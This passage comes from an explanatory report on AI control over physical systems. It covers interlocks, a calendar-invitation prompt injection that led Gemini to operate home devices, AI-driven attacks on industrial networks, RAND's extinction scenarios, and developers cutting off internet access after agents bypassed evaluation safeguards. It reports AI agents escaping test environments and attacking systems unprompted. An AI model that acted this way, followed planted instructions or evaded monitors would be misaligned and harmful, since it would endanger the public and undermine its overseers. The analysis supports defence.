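6. An analyser downstream measures the chlorine. Its reading goes back to the controller, the operators' screens and the assistant's prompt.

The equipment in steps 3 to 6 is operational technology, meaning the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power, water and manufacturing. Hammer points out in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that thirty years ago, someone had to walk into the building to change how a plant dosed its chemicals. Operators and equipment suppliers now log in remotely, so the connections an AI system would need often already exist.

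Many industrial devices do little to check where a command came from, so a controller may be unable to distinguish the model's commands from an intruder's. The controller may also carry out a mistaken command. If the model mixes up two units and sends a command for ten times the intended dose, the controller may accept it because the dose is a valid number in the right format.

The readings a device sends back can also be wrong. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion piece, describes how someone could change a controller's settings while the operators' display still showed a normal process. A US government advisory from April 2026 reported that attackers had altered the information on operators' screens. An operator who suspects this has to inspect the machine in person.

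### Speed, damage and bystanders

In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of its employees to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. One team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, without noticing that the other team's table was less than five metres away. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone. The team made this arithmetic error, but a model could make the same one. The people in the robot's path had not written the command and had a few seconds to react.

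Physical damage is also harder to undo than most damage to data. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup. In France, hackers tampered with supermarket refrigeration systems, which spoiled food and started fires, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Restoring the correct temperature would not have made the food safe to eat. Yeni Şafak doesn't connect AI to that attack.

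Sensors fail in ways that software may not recognise. One team at Anthropic trained its robot to detect green balls, and the detection worked until someone put the ball on green artificial grass. A missing reading can be worse than a wrong one. If a chlorine analyser loses its connection, some software keeps displaying the last value it received, and a controller that relies on this value will not change the dose, whatever happens to the water. Engineers can program the controller to treat a lost signal as a fault and sound an alarm, but they have to anticipate the problem.

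Stopping a machine can be difficult even when it has a stop button. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell on an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and became trapped by his clothing. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he later died. Some machines also have to be shut down in a particular order. If a chemical plant cuts off its cooling water before it stops the reaction, the shutdown can cause an explosion.

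Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was usually the technical means in cases of physical harm and legal authority in cases of informational or economic harm. These percentages may not hold for AI accidents in general, because the data include only reported incidents.

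### Interlocks

An interlock is an independent mechanism that blocks an unsafe action whatever command the machine receives. For example, a float switch in a tank can cut the power to the filling pump when the liquid reaches a certain height. It works the same way whether an operator, an AI system or an intruder started the pump.

In January 2024, attackers guessed the password to a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes, according to Hammer. A float switch wired directly to the pump might have prevented this, whereas an intruder who can operate the control software may be able to change a limit set there.

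An interlock therefore needs its own sensor and settings that nobody can change over the network. The earlier calculation for the utility's pumps implied about 53 harmful dose adjustments a year. If an interlock blocks 99% of them, about one gets through every two years. But if the interlock shares the controller's analyser, and a faulty analyser causes 5% of the harmful adjustments, the interlock would miss all of those. About three a year would then get through (53 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01)).

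Interlocks protect only against dangers that engineers have foreseen and can measure. A limit on the maximum dose would not stop the assistant from dosing properly before each morning's laboratory sample and too little afterwards. Engineers also need to know which state is safe. Switching off a chlorine pump prevents an overdose, but untreated water will reach people's taps unless something also closes the outlet.

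### Household devices

Many homes have internet-connected lights, locks and heating that a voice assistant can operate. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that a stranger could operate some of these devices by sending the owner a calendar invitation.

Researchers put a prompt injection in the title of a calendar invitation. When the calendar's owner asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events, it read the title along with the rest of the calendar. The injection contained instructions for Gemini to wait until the owner said something like "thanks", and then to use its connection to Google Home. In the researchers' own tests, Gemini opened the windows of an apartment, turned on a boiler and switched on the lights.

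Google had designed the assistant so that the part reading the calendar could not directly start the part controlling the home. The delay got around this rule because the planted text was by then part of the main conversation, and the main model was allowed to use both parts.

Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attacks, including deleting appointments and streaming video from the user's phone. They scored each threat by its likelihood and its worst effect, and rated 73% of the threats as high to critical. Opening a window scored high as a safety risk because a burglar could climb in, while controlling the boiler and lights scored lower. These ratings depend on the researchers' own scale. They also tested only their own accounts, so the study shows that the attacks were possible but not how often they would work on other people.

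An attacker needed little more than the victim's email address, although a victim who accepted calendar invitations only from known senders would have been harder to reach. The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google began requiring confirmation for more sensitive actions and added software to detect planted instructions. A confirmation request works much like an interlock, provided the owner reads it before approving the action. The researchers estimated that suitable defences could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

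### Robots

In Project Fetch, Anthropic randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks with a robot, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors, because the internet offered many methods and some of the advice was wrong. Claude could not yet do the work alone.

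Less than a year later, it mostly could. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated part of the experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The table shows times for the four tasks that both human teams had completed.

| Who programmed the robot | Time for four tasks |
|---|---|
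| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

The model also completed a fifth task that the team without Claude had failed to complete, and its times varied little across three trials. Anthropic had not particularly tried to improve its models at robotics, so the gain seems to have come from general improvements in the models.

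Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could walk the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but could not control the push well enough to bring it back. People using the hand controller succeeded because they could see the ball drift, judge how their last movement had caused the drift, and adjust the next one. The human teams had also failed to write a program that did this, although a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded.

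The model wrote software for a robot reliably but struggled with delicate movement. The experiment used one kind of robot in a friendly setting, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The tasks also left out the lowest level of control, such as how the robot moves its legs, which the manufacturer had already solved. Even so, an AI system that gains access to an unfamiliar machine may now need minutes rather than hours to learn how to use it, which would remove one practical barrier.

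### Vehicles and drones

Vehicles leave less time to correct a mistake. A car at motorway speed travels about 30 metres a second, so it would cover about 60 metres if a model took two seconds to respond. A language model is better suited to choosing a route than to braking for a child, and a designer could leave the brakes to faster, specialised software. The model could still cause harm by choosing a dangerous route, such as one that takes a delivery drone across an airport.

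A stop command is also harder to design for vehicles. A car can usually pull over, but one that stops suddenly in a tunnel may cause a crash. A four-rotor drone that cuts its motors will fall on anyone below, so it needs enough power and working sensors to land. If an attacker interferes with its position signal, even an order to return home could send it to the wrong place.

In 2015, long before anyone connected a language model to a vehicle, outsiders remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee. Nassi and colleagues credit that attack with changing how people saw the security of connected cars. They give the hijacking of a moving car their highest score for harm to safety because it can kill. They expect manufacturers to build language models into self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots, which could make planted text dangerous on the road as well as at home. Their experiments didn't involve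 vehicles, but Stein's survey found that developers had already published tools that let agents navigate drones.

### Industrial controllers

AISI has tested whether models can attack industrial equipment on a simulated network called Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the test as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview failed to complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computers between it and the industrial ones, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

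A newer version of the same model succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI made the attack easier by giving the model initial access to a small network with no defenders. Models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI can't say how they would perform against a well-protected plant.

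In a study published on 6 October 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen used real equipment to build an isolated imitation of a factory with hundreds of devices, including controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. It gave two advanced models, whose names it withheld, the boundaries of the network and general directions but no engineering documents. The models achieved all eight attack goals Booz Allen set, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the industrial controls. In another, a model took over the robotic arm and moved it.

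The supervisory software had open connections to 14 devices, so a model that took it over could send commands to all of them and change what operators saw on their screens. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own commands, as a skilled engineer could have, but they did in one run what might have taken several specialists days.

People approved each break-in and each physical action before it happened, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). The test therefore doesn't show that the models could have finished unsupervised. Firewalls and divisions within the network slowed the models or blocked particular actions, and in one run a switch set to local control prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. When blocked, the models often tried another route.

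The security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked for complete attack plans, 2,520 times in all. It never carried out the plans. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts, while the best model whose weights anyone can download did so in 36.2%. The plans sometimes skipped essential steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. Frenos also has an interest in alarming results because it sells security.

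The best-documented attempt on real industrial equipment happened in January 2026, at a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. Unknown attackers had used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations. The industrial security company Dragos examined more than 350 of the files they left behind, mostly AI-written malicious scripts. According to its report, *AI in the Breach*, the attackers had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems. They asked Claude to explore the utility's office network, and it identified a gateway to the pumps and drains as a valuable target. Claude then researched the supplier's manuals, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attackers reached the controls.

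AI may also have played a part in a wave of attacks on American water systems later that year. In August, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a common type of industrial device involved in the attacks (Sabin, 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*). In some towns the attackers changed the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. By October the attacks had disrupted utilities in at least seven states, but Help Net Security noted that nobody had publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI.

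### Automated laboratories

Models already give good advice about laboratory work. AISI's report on AI trends found that models could write plans for biological experiments that later proved feasible in a laboratory. It also found that the best systems were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people work out why an experiment had failed. Both findings are about advice, though, and a model that gives good advice may still be poor at operating equipment.

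In an automated laboratory, a model could send its plan directly to machines. A liquid-handling robot would measure and mix the ingredients, an incubator would keep them warm and a sensor would record the result. The model could then use that result to choose the next experiment, in the same loop that an agent uses with software. A laboratory that tested 96 mixtures at a time, three times a day, would complete 2,016 tests in a week without needing a technician to do each one.

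People would still have to buy the ingredients, load them, clear blocked tubes and throw away the waste. This gives them a simple safeguard, since a robot can mix only what somebody has put within its reach. The safeguard is weaker when harmless ingredients can combine into something dangerous, and the people who load the machine may not know what it will make. In an ordinary laboratory, the technician who mixes the ingredients can also ask what the experiment is for.

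An automated laboratory could replace some of the manual skill that a person with harmful intentions would need for biological work. A company that rents out such laboratories over the internet would therefore need to check both its customers and their experiments.

### Control that owners grant, lose or leave open to misuse

These examples involve different routes to a device, and a precaution that blocks one route may do nothing about another.

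| How the control arises | Example | What can go wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner gives it to the AI system | Opus 4.7 and the robot dog | The model makes a mistake or pursues the wrong goal | Narrow permissions, human approval and interlocks |
| The AI system seizes it through a network | Booz Allen's tests; the failed attempt near Monterrey | Someone directs the system to attack, or it attacks on its own initiative | Good passwords, divided networks, alarms and interlocks |
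| An outsider misuses control that the owner gave | The calendar invitation and Gemini | The model follows a stranger's instructions | Separating untrusted text from device controls, confirmation requests and interlocks |

The calendar attack worked without breaking into Google Home, because the owner had already connected Gemini to it. A better password on the window's controls would not have helped, and a confirmation request in Gemini would not have stopped a burglar who attacked those controls directly. Only the interlock appears in every row of the table, because it acts on the machine regardless of where the command comes from.

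### Whether a capable system could reach the devices anyway

Refusing to give an AI system control of a device may seem pointless if models can already break into industrial networks. The Booz Allen results support this argument, as does the fact that Claude picked out the gateway near Monterrey without being asked. Much of the equipment is also poorly protected. In 2023, attackers got into an internet-connected water controller near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, that still had its default password. Hammer reports that the attackers compromised at least 75 controllers of the same make across the United States.

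But the argument holds only if the system is trying to break into devices. An assistant that misplaces a decimal point has no reason to break into a pump to carry out its mistake. In the utility example, withholding control would mean that all 53 harmful commands a year had to go through an operator before reaching the pumps. It would also protect against planted instructions, since text in a stranger's calendar invitation can't make the assistant open a window it isn't connected to.

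A system that tries to seize control of physical devices may fail. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting into a utility's office network, a 30% chance of reaching the pumps from there and a 20% chance of doing so before anyone notices. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 0.3% chance of success, whereas a system that already has control is certain to succeed. But an attacker who tried 100 such utilities would have about a 26% chance of reaching the pumps in at least one (1 − 0.997^100). Withholding control from a utility's AI assistant protects the utility from that assistant, but does little against attackers who can choose among thousands of targets.

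Control that a utility has granted to an AI assistant is also harder to monitor than control gained by breaking in. A password-guessing campaign against a gateway produces hundreds of failed logins, which security staff can look for, but a harmful command from an authorised assistant arrives through the normal route and looks like the thousands of harmless ones before it. An intruder who takes over the assistant can use the same route.

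The argument will become stronger if models keep improving as attackers. Mythos Preview went from failing Cooling Tower to completing it within about a month, and several agents in 2026 attacked outside systems without anyone asking them to. For now, direct control greatly increases the risk from mistakes and planted instructions. It adds the least risk where a device is already on the internet with its factory password, because an attacker can take control without the owner's help.

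The owner's ability to take back control also depends on having staff who can run the equipment without the system. When the attackers got into the controller near Aliquippa, the operators disconnected it and ran the station by hand. A utility that had left its pumps to an AI system for ten years might no longer employ anyone who knew how to do this.

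## What a digital-only system would still need from the physical world

A digital-only system can steal money without handling cash, because a bank's computers carry out the transfer. But to build a weapon or hold on to power for decades, it would need someone to supply materials, equipment and labour.

### Four outcomes in order of physical demand

| Outcome | What it needs | Who would supply it | How long the system must keep running |
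|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and disruption | Computers and networks | Their owners, who already have | Minutes to weeks |
| Deaths through failed infrastructure | Water, power or hospital equipment that depends on computers | Its owners, who already have | Perhaps only until the failure starts |
| Mass-casualty weapons | Materials, a laboratory or factory, skilled work and a means of delivery | Accomplices, deceived workers or robots | Months or years |
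| Lasting loss of human control | Electricity, chips, repairs and a way to enforce decisions | Cooperative people, or machines that can replace them | Indefinitely |

Digital-only systems can already commit theft and cause disruption. In the incidents of 2026, agents entered databases and ran their code on strangers' computers without physical help from anyone.

An attacker can kill people without building anything, by disabling infrastructure they already rely on. If an attack on a power company's computers causes a long blackout, water pumps stop, and a hospital whose generator runs out of fuel has to move its patients. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish failures that spread like this from a shared weakness that disables several services at once, such as a fault in software that many hospitals use. They point out that one action could start a chain of failures that continues without the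 AI system. The attacker therefore needs very little, but also has little control over how many people die. Repair crews restore power lines, operators run pumps by hand and neighbouring regions send help, so the death toll depends largely on how long the repairs take.

A weapon that could kill millions of people is hard to produce. Unless an attacker can take over an existing one, somebody has to obtain the materials, do the laboratory or factory work and deliver the weapon. An AI model can explain the work, but an explanation may not be enough for someone who has never done it.

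### Novices in a biology laboratory

The largest public test of this question is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76). The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

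The participants' tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a type of virus that researchers often use to carry genes into cells. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the usual safety filters.

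The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI models completed it, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without them. One more success in the group with models would have made the rates almost equal.

Some of the results suggest that hands-on skill is an obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text. But they had also expected novices to struggle to grow cells, and 55.3% of those with only the internet succeeded. Of those with models, 68.8% succeeded, on average about six days sooner. Assembling DNA was harder, and the models often gave wrong sequences and materials for it. Part of the difficulty was therefore bad advice, which better models could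 correct.

The trial is too small to show that the models made no difference. For the core sequence, the 95% confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

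These numbers make it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 provided a very large benefit, but they are little evidence about later models. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last few weeks. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors in analysing DNA, and they warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

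The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But an AI system seeking help could try to hire a trained technician instead of a novice, or send the work to an automated laboratory.

### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined whether an AI system that was trying to kill every human could succeed. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a scenario that would disprove it.

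Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) quotes the report's conclusions.

| Scenario | Main obstacle to extinction | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Weapons cannot reach everyone, and some people would survive the fallout and cold | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
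| Engineered pathogens | Isolated communities would survive the first outbreak | RAND cannot rule it out, or say whether it is likely |
| Deliberate climate change | Someone would have to make huge amounts of potent greenhouse gases without others stopping it | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

RAND considered three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. A government might build AI into its nuclear decision-making, an AI system might deceive the people who can order a launch, or it might take control of the weapons without authorisation. Even if an AI system set off all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer expects that some people would survive. The explosions would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

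A pathogen would have to kill almost everyone to cause human extinction. A disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would leave about 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Even a death rate of about 99.99994% would leave 5,000 of the world's eight billion people. Still, he thinks someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that came close to 100%. The system would then need people or capable robots to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves, at a time when most people would be dead.

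The climate scenario needs no follow-up of that kind if enough gas reaches the atmosphere. According to Vermeer, ordinary carbon dioxide emissions would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could. Factories produce more plastic than that in a year. Making that much gas in secret would still be very hard. A programme that needed 300 million tonnes of raw materials over ten years would have to receive about 3,300 lorry loads of 25 tonnes every day, and scientists could also detect the gases in the air.

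RAND concluded that an AI system would need all of the following to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection

The need to operate without people seems weaker in the climate scenario. According to Vermeer, some of these gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, so they would keep warming the planet after the system that ordered them lost power.

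An attacker could also combine methods. RAND points out that a pathogen would not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. A small population would also be more vulnerable to the next disaster. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on possible causes, notes that some cataclysms of the distant past might wipe out humans if they happened now. RAND concludes that extinction is implausible unless someone deliberately seeks it, and very difficult even then. That conclusion is convincing for the methods RAND examined, but it does not cover less complete disasters or technologies that nobody has invented.

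### Losing control without mass death

The strongest criticism of RAND's study is of its choice of extinction as the outcome. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, argues that a system could take control while leaving nearly everyone alive. It gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. Once an AI system had control, the group argues, it could bring about extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

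The comparison shows that conquest can require far fewer deaths than extinction. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in the country and could bomb other cities. A digital-only system would need people or machines to carry out its threats and enforce its orders afterwards. It might get them by hiring people, as the group suggests, or by gaining influence over a government that has an army and police. Either way, the system would depend on people who might change sides.

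Sienicki and Sienicki analyse three disastrous endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. In irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the ability to rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have lost meaningful influence over the future and every realistic way of regaining it.

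This makes a difference to how researchers should add up the risk. In words, the two authors' calculation is:

chance of a permanent loss = chance of a catastrophe × chance that it leads to a permanent loss + chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe

They give no values, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening, and people would avoid all three endpoints after 95% of such catastrophes. The risk from this route is then 0.1% (5% of 2%). If there is also a 0.4% chance of losing control gradually, without any catastrophe, the total risk is 0.5%, and four-fifths of it comes from the gradual route. A study limited to wars, plagues and poisoned air would miss that four-fifths.

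Gradual loss of control requires little new from the physical world, because people would supply whatever the AI systems needed. A government might let AI systems manage its power grid, then its courts and then its budget, because the systems did each job better. Officials could keep the legal right to switch the systems off long after they had lost any workable alternative. Sienicki and Sienicki say that delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment. People who keep the skills and institutions to take decisions back have not permanently lost control, and proving that a loss is permanent requires much more evidence than showing that people depend on a system.

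RAND says extinction would require somebody to intend it, while Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophic harm requires neither hostility nor an intention to harm people. These claims are compatible because RAND's applies only to extinction through its three scenarios. Nobody would make hundreds of millions of tonnes of a dangerous gas and hide it by accident, but people could hand over authority step by step without any person or machine planning the result.

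The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* concluded that no current system appears able to take control by itself, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios explains that systems would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. In the incidents of July 2026, after the safety report came out, agents showed some of these abilities for hours or days, but keeping control of a country would require them for years.

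### Electricity, chips and repair

To keep itself running for years, an AI system would have to secure the electricity, cooling and spare parts that people now supply. New chips come from factories that depend on specialised machines, very pure chemicals and engineers in several countries.

A digital-only system would need electricity much more urgently than new chips. A data centre that loses outside power stops within minutes, or within days if it has generators and fuel. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year (a rate invented for illustration) and nobody could replace them, about half would still work after six and a half years. A system that lost its human suppliers could therefore keep running for a while if it still had electricity, but it would have to rebuild a large part of modern industry before its hardware wore out.

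Some sceptics think AI could not cause extinction because it depends on human infrastructure. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI risk, describes one speaker's argument that AI will probably become extremely intelligent before it can maintain itself. On this view, if civilisation collapsed while AI still needed human infrastructure, the AI would stop working and some people would survive. RAND's report also says that a pandemic that killed enough people would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure that AI now relies on.

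This is a good argument against complete extinction in the near future, but a much weaker one against other disasters. Billions of people could die before the last data centre lost power. A system might also fail to foresee that its actions would destroy its own electricity supply.

A system that did plan ahead could keep people working for it without their knowledge. Power station staff don't know what most of their customers' computers are doing. If an AI system controlled a company's bank account, it could pay for electricity and repairs as any other customer does, and the technicians who replaced its failed parts would have no reason to think anything was unusual. This would work only while the economy kept functioning and the company's owners, auditors and bank noticed nothing wrong. This arrangement could therefore support a system that was gaining influence slowly, but not one that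 was killing the people it relied on.

Alternatively, a system might wait until robots could do the work. A separate RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries." The paper also predicts that robots will do more good than harm in most settings, and that proper use of existing safety practices could reduce the danger. Even if robots became common, they could not replace people until they could mine metals, repair power lines, run chip factories and build more robots.

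Waiting is also risky for the system. Developers replace their models often, and a hidden system could be discovered or lose its access in an ordinary security update. If the chance of any of these happening were 20% each year, the system would have only about an 11% chance of lasting ten years (0.8^10). A system that is still hiding therefore has good reason to act soon, though one that nobody could remove might be able to wait, as the Existential Risk Observatory argues.

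### Molecular machines

None of these obstacles would necessarily apply to a system that could use technology very different from today's. Some people expect a superintelligent system to invent something that removes them, and the usual example is nanotechnology, meaning molecule-sized machines. Vermeer mentions this claim but did not include it in RAND's scenarios. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced system would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change.

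People who take molecular machines seriously point to living cells, which already build complicated structures from molecules and copy themselves. If a system could design an artificial machine that did the same, it might need people to make only the first tiny batch, which would then copy itself. One gram of such machines, doubling every hour, would become about a million tonnes in 40 hours (2^40 grams) if it never ran short of energy or materials. The system could then rely on a single order to a laboratory instead of the factories, lorries and workers that make other plans slow and easy to notice.

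*Why They Disagree* includes the objection that Earth does not have enough energy or materials for an AI system to take over the planet's resources, and that a system that destroyed its surroundings would also destroy itself. This objection is strong against the idea of machines that consume everything, but weaker against smaller plans, since an ordinary disease can spread around the world on the energy it takes from its hosts.

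A more important disagreement is whether a system could design such a machine mainly by thinking. The first attempt might work if the system could predict accurately how every part would behave. Otherwise, it would have to run experiments and learn from the failures, as human engineers do. A design that needed 50 rounds of laboratory testing, each lasting two weeks, would take almost two years even if the system did all its thinking instantly, and the laboratory staff would have many chances to ask what they were making. Simulations could reduce the number of rounds only where they matched reality, and for an entirely new kind of machine, the system would need experiments to find out whether they did.

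Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular machine, so there is no record of how many rounds of design and testing it would take. Living cells show that molecular machines can exist and copy themselves, but cells took billions of years to evolve, so we can't use them to estimate how quickly a designer could produce new ones. The possibility of such machines is a reason for caution about very advanced systems, but it is poor evidence that a system could skip the slow work of getting materials, testing designs and finding people to help.

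## Keeping AI systems off the live internet

A digital-only system that needs money, materials or helpers usually has to look for them online. Keeping it off live websites blocks many harmful plans early and prevents ordinary mistakes from affecting strangers. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI did this for some of their work on new models, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Their restrictions are much looser than those researchers proposed in 2012 for oracles, which are sealed AI systems that only answer questions.

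### Four levels of connection

| Connection | What it prevents | What work it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| None | All direct contact with outside systems | Email, purchases, current information and remote work on the system |
| Stored copies of the web | Messages, orders and attacks that reach real websites | Anything very recent, and any task that changes something online |
| A short list of approved destinations | Contact with all other sites | Open-ended research and dealing with new companies |
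| Open access with monitoring | Harmful actions that the monitor recognises in time | Very little |

An air-gapped system has no cable or radio link to an outside network. Erik Vaughan, a security entrepreneur, distinguishes an air gap from a software setting that turns the internet off. He points out in a talk described in Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty* that OpenAI's test environment in July relied on such a setting. An engineer can get a setting wrong without noticing, which is harder to do with an air gap because there is no connection to misconfigure.

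Some isolated systems still have to exchange data with the outside. A data diode is hardware that lets data through in only one direction. A water utility could use one to send pressure readings from its pumps to its office, and nobody could send a command back through it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes running AI models in data centres built around these devices, mainly to stop hostile governments from stealing or altering the models. According to RAND, developers could build such centres with existing technology. But the software in them would be fixed and few people could enter, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

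A developer can save many web pages in advance so that an agent can read them without contacting the websites. When the agent requests an address, software returns the saved page, or an error if there isn't one. The request never reaches the website's owner, so the agent can't leak private information in the address or submit a real form by accident. For the agent to practise filling in forms, someone has to build an imitation of the site that responds as the real one would.

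OpenAI also sells a form of this. Some organisations that use ChatGPT can limit its searches to stored pages. OpenAI warns them that pages may be missing, incomplete or out of date, and it doesn't promise to refresh any particular page on a schedule. Search Engine Roundtable reports that the results may not show when a page was saved. A stored page can still contain malicious instructions, which could lead an agent to give its user a false answer. The agent could not send the user's data to the attacker through a web request, but it might do so by email if it had an email account.

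A list of approved destinations suits work that always uses the same few services, such as a programming agent that might need only its company's own code and one public library of software. The protection depends on what each approved site accepts. If strangers can post files or comments on a site, an agent that can reach it may be able to publish something there or leave messages for other agents. Longer lists are also harder to check and more likely to include a service with a weakness that leads to the wider internet. If each of ten services had an independent 5% chance of such a weakness, the chance that at least one had it would be about 40% (1 − 0.95^10).

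When a model has open internet access, the developer relies on catching harmful actions as they happen. During its summer pause in testing, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones, to watch for models that probe or try to leave a test environment. When the classifier flags a tool call, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, Anthropic tested its newer detection and blocking tools on the incidents it had just disclosed, and the tools blocked every one, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. This is only modest evidence that the tools would block the next incident, because Anthropic already knew what the disclosed incidents looked like.

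In an open letter, 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ask organisations to disconnect models by default if the models can find and exploit software flaws. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) explains that the letter allows for some models to stay connected. When developers decide what those models may do, the signatories want them to consider how hard the models' behaviour is to predict.

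### What Anthropic and OpenAI decided

In a report on 9 October that also disclosed the false murder tip, Anthropic announced that it was extending an earlier restriction on live internet access to all its internal evaluations. OpenAI followed on 23 October with a policy on training.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Work without live access | All internal evaluations | Training of frontier models, its most advanced ones |
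| What replaces live access | Offline versions of some public tests; Anthropic dropped others | Stored and indexed web pages, with applications to practise on |
| Condition for restoring access | Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable | Safeguards improve enough to "justify broader internet access" |
| Public products | Still online | Still online |

OpenAI's agents still have browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but these run in closed spaces. An agent may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". Some tests may therefore still use it.

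The computers that run the training are not fully cut off either. After the Hugging Face intrusion in July, OpenAI reduced the connections through which a model might reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication (checking the identity of users and programs), according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. These connections are for the researchers and their software, and the models are not supposed to use them. OpenAI has since tightened its network restrictions further.

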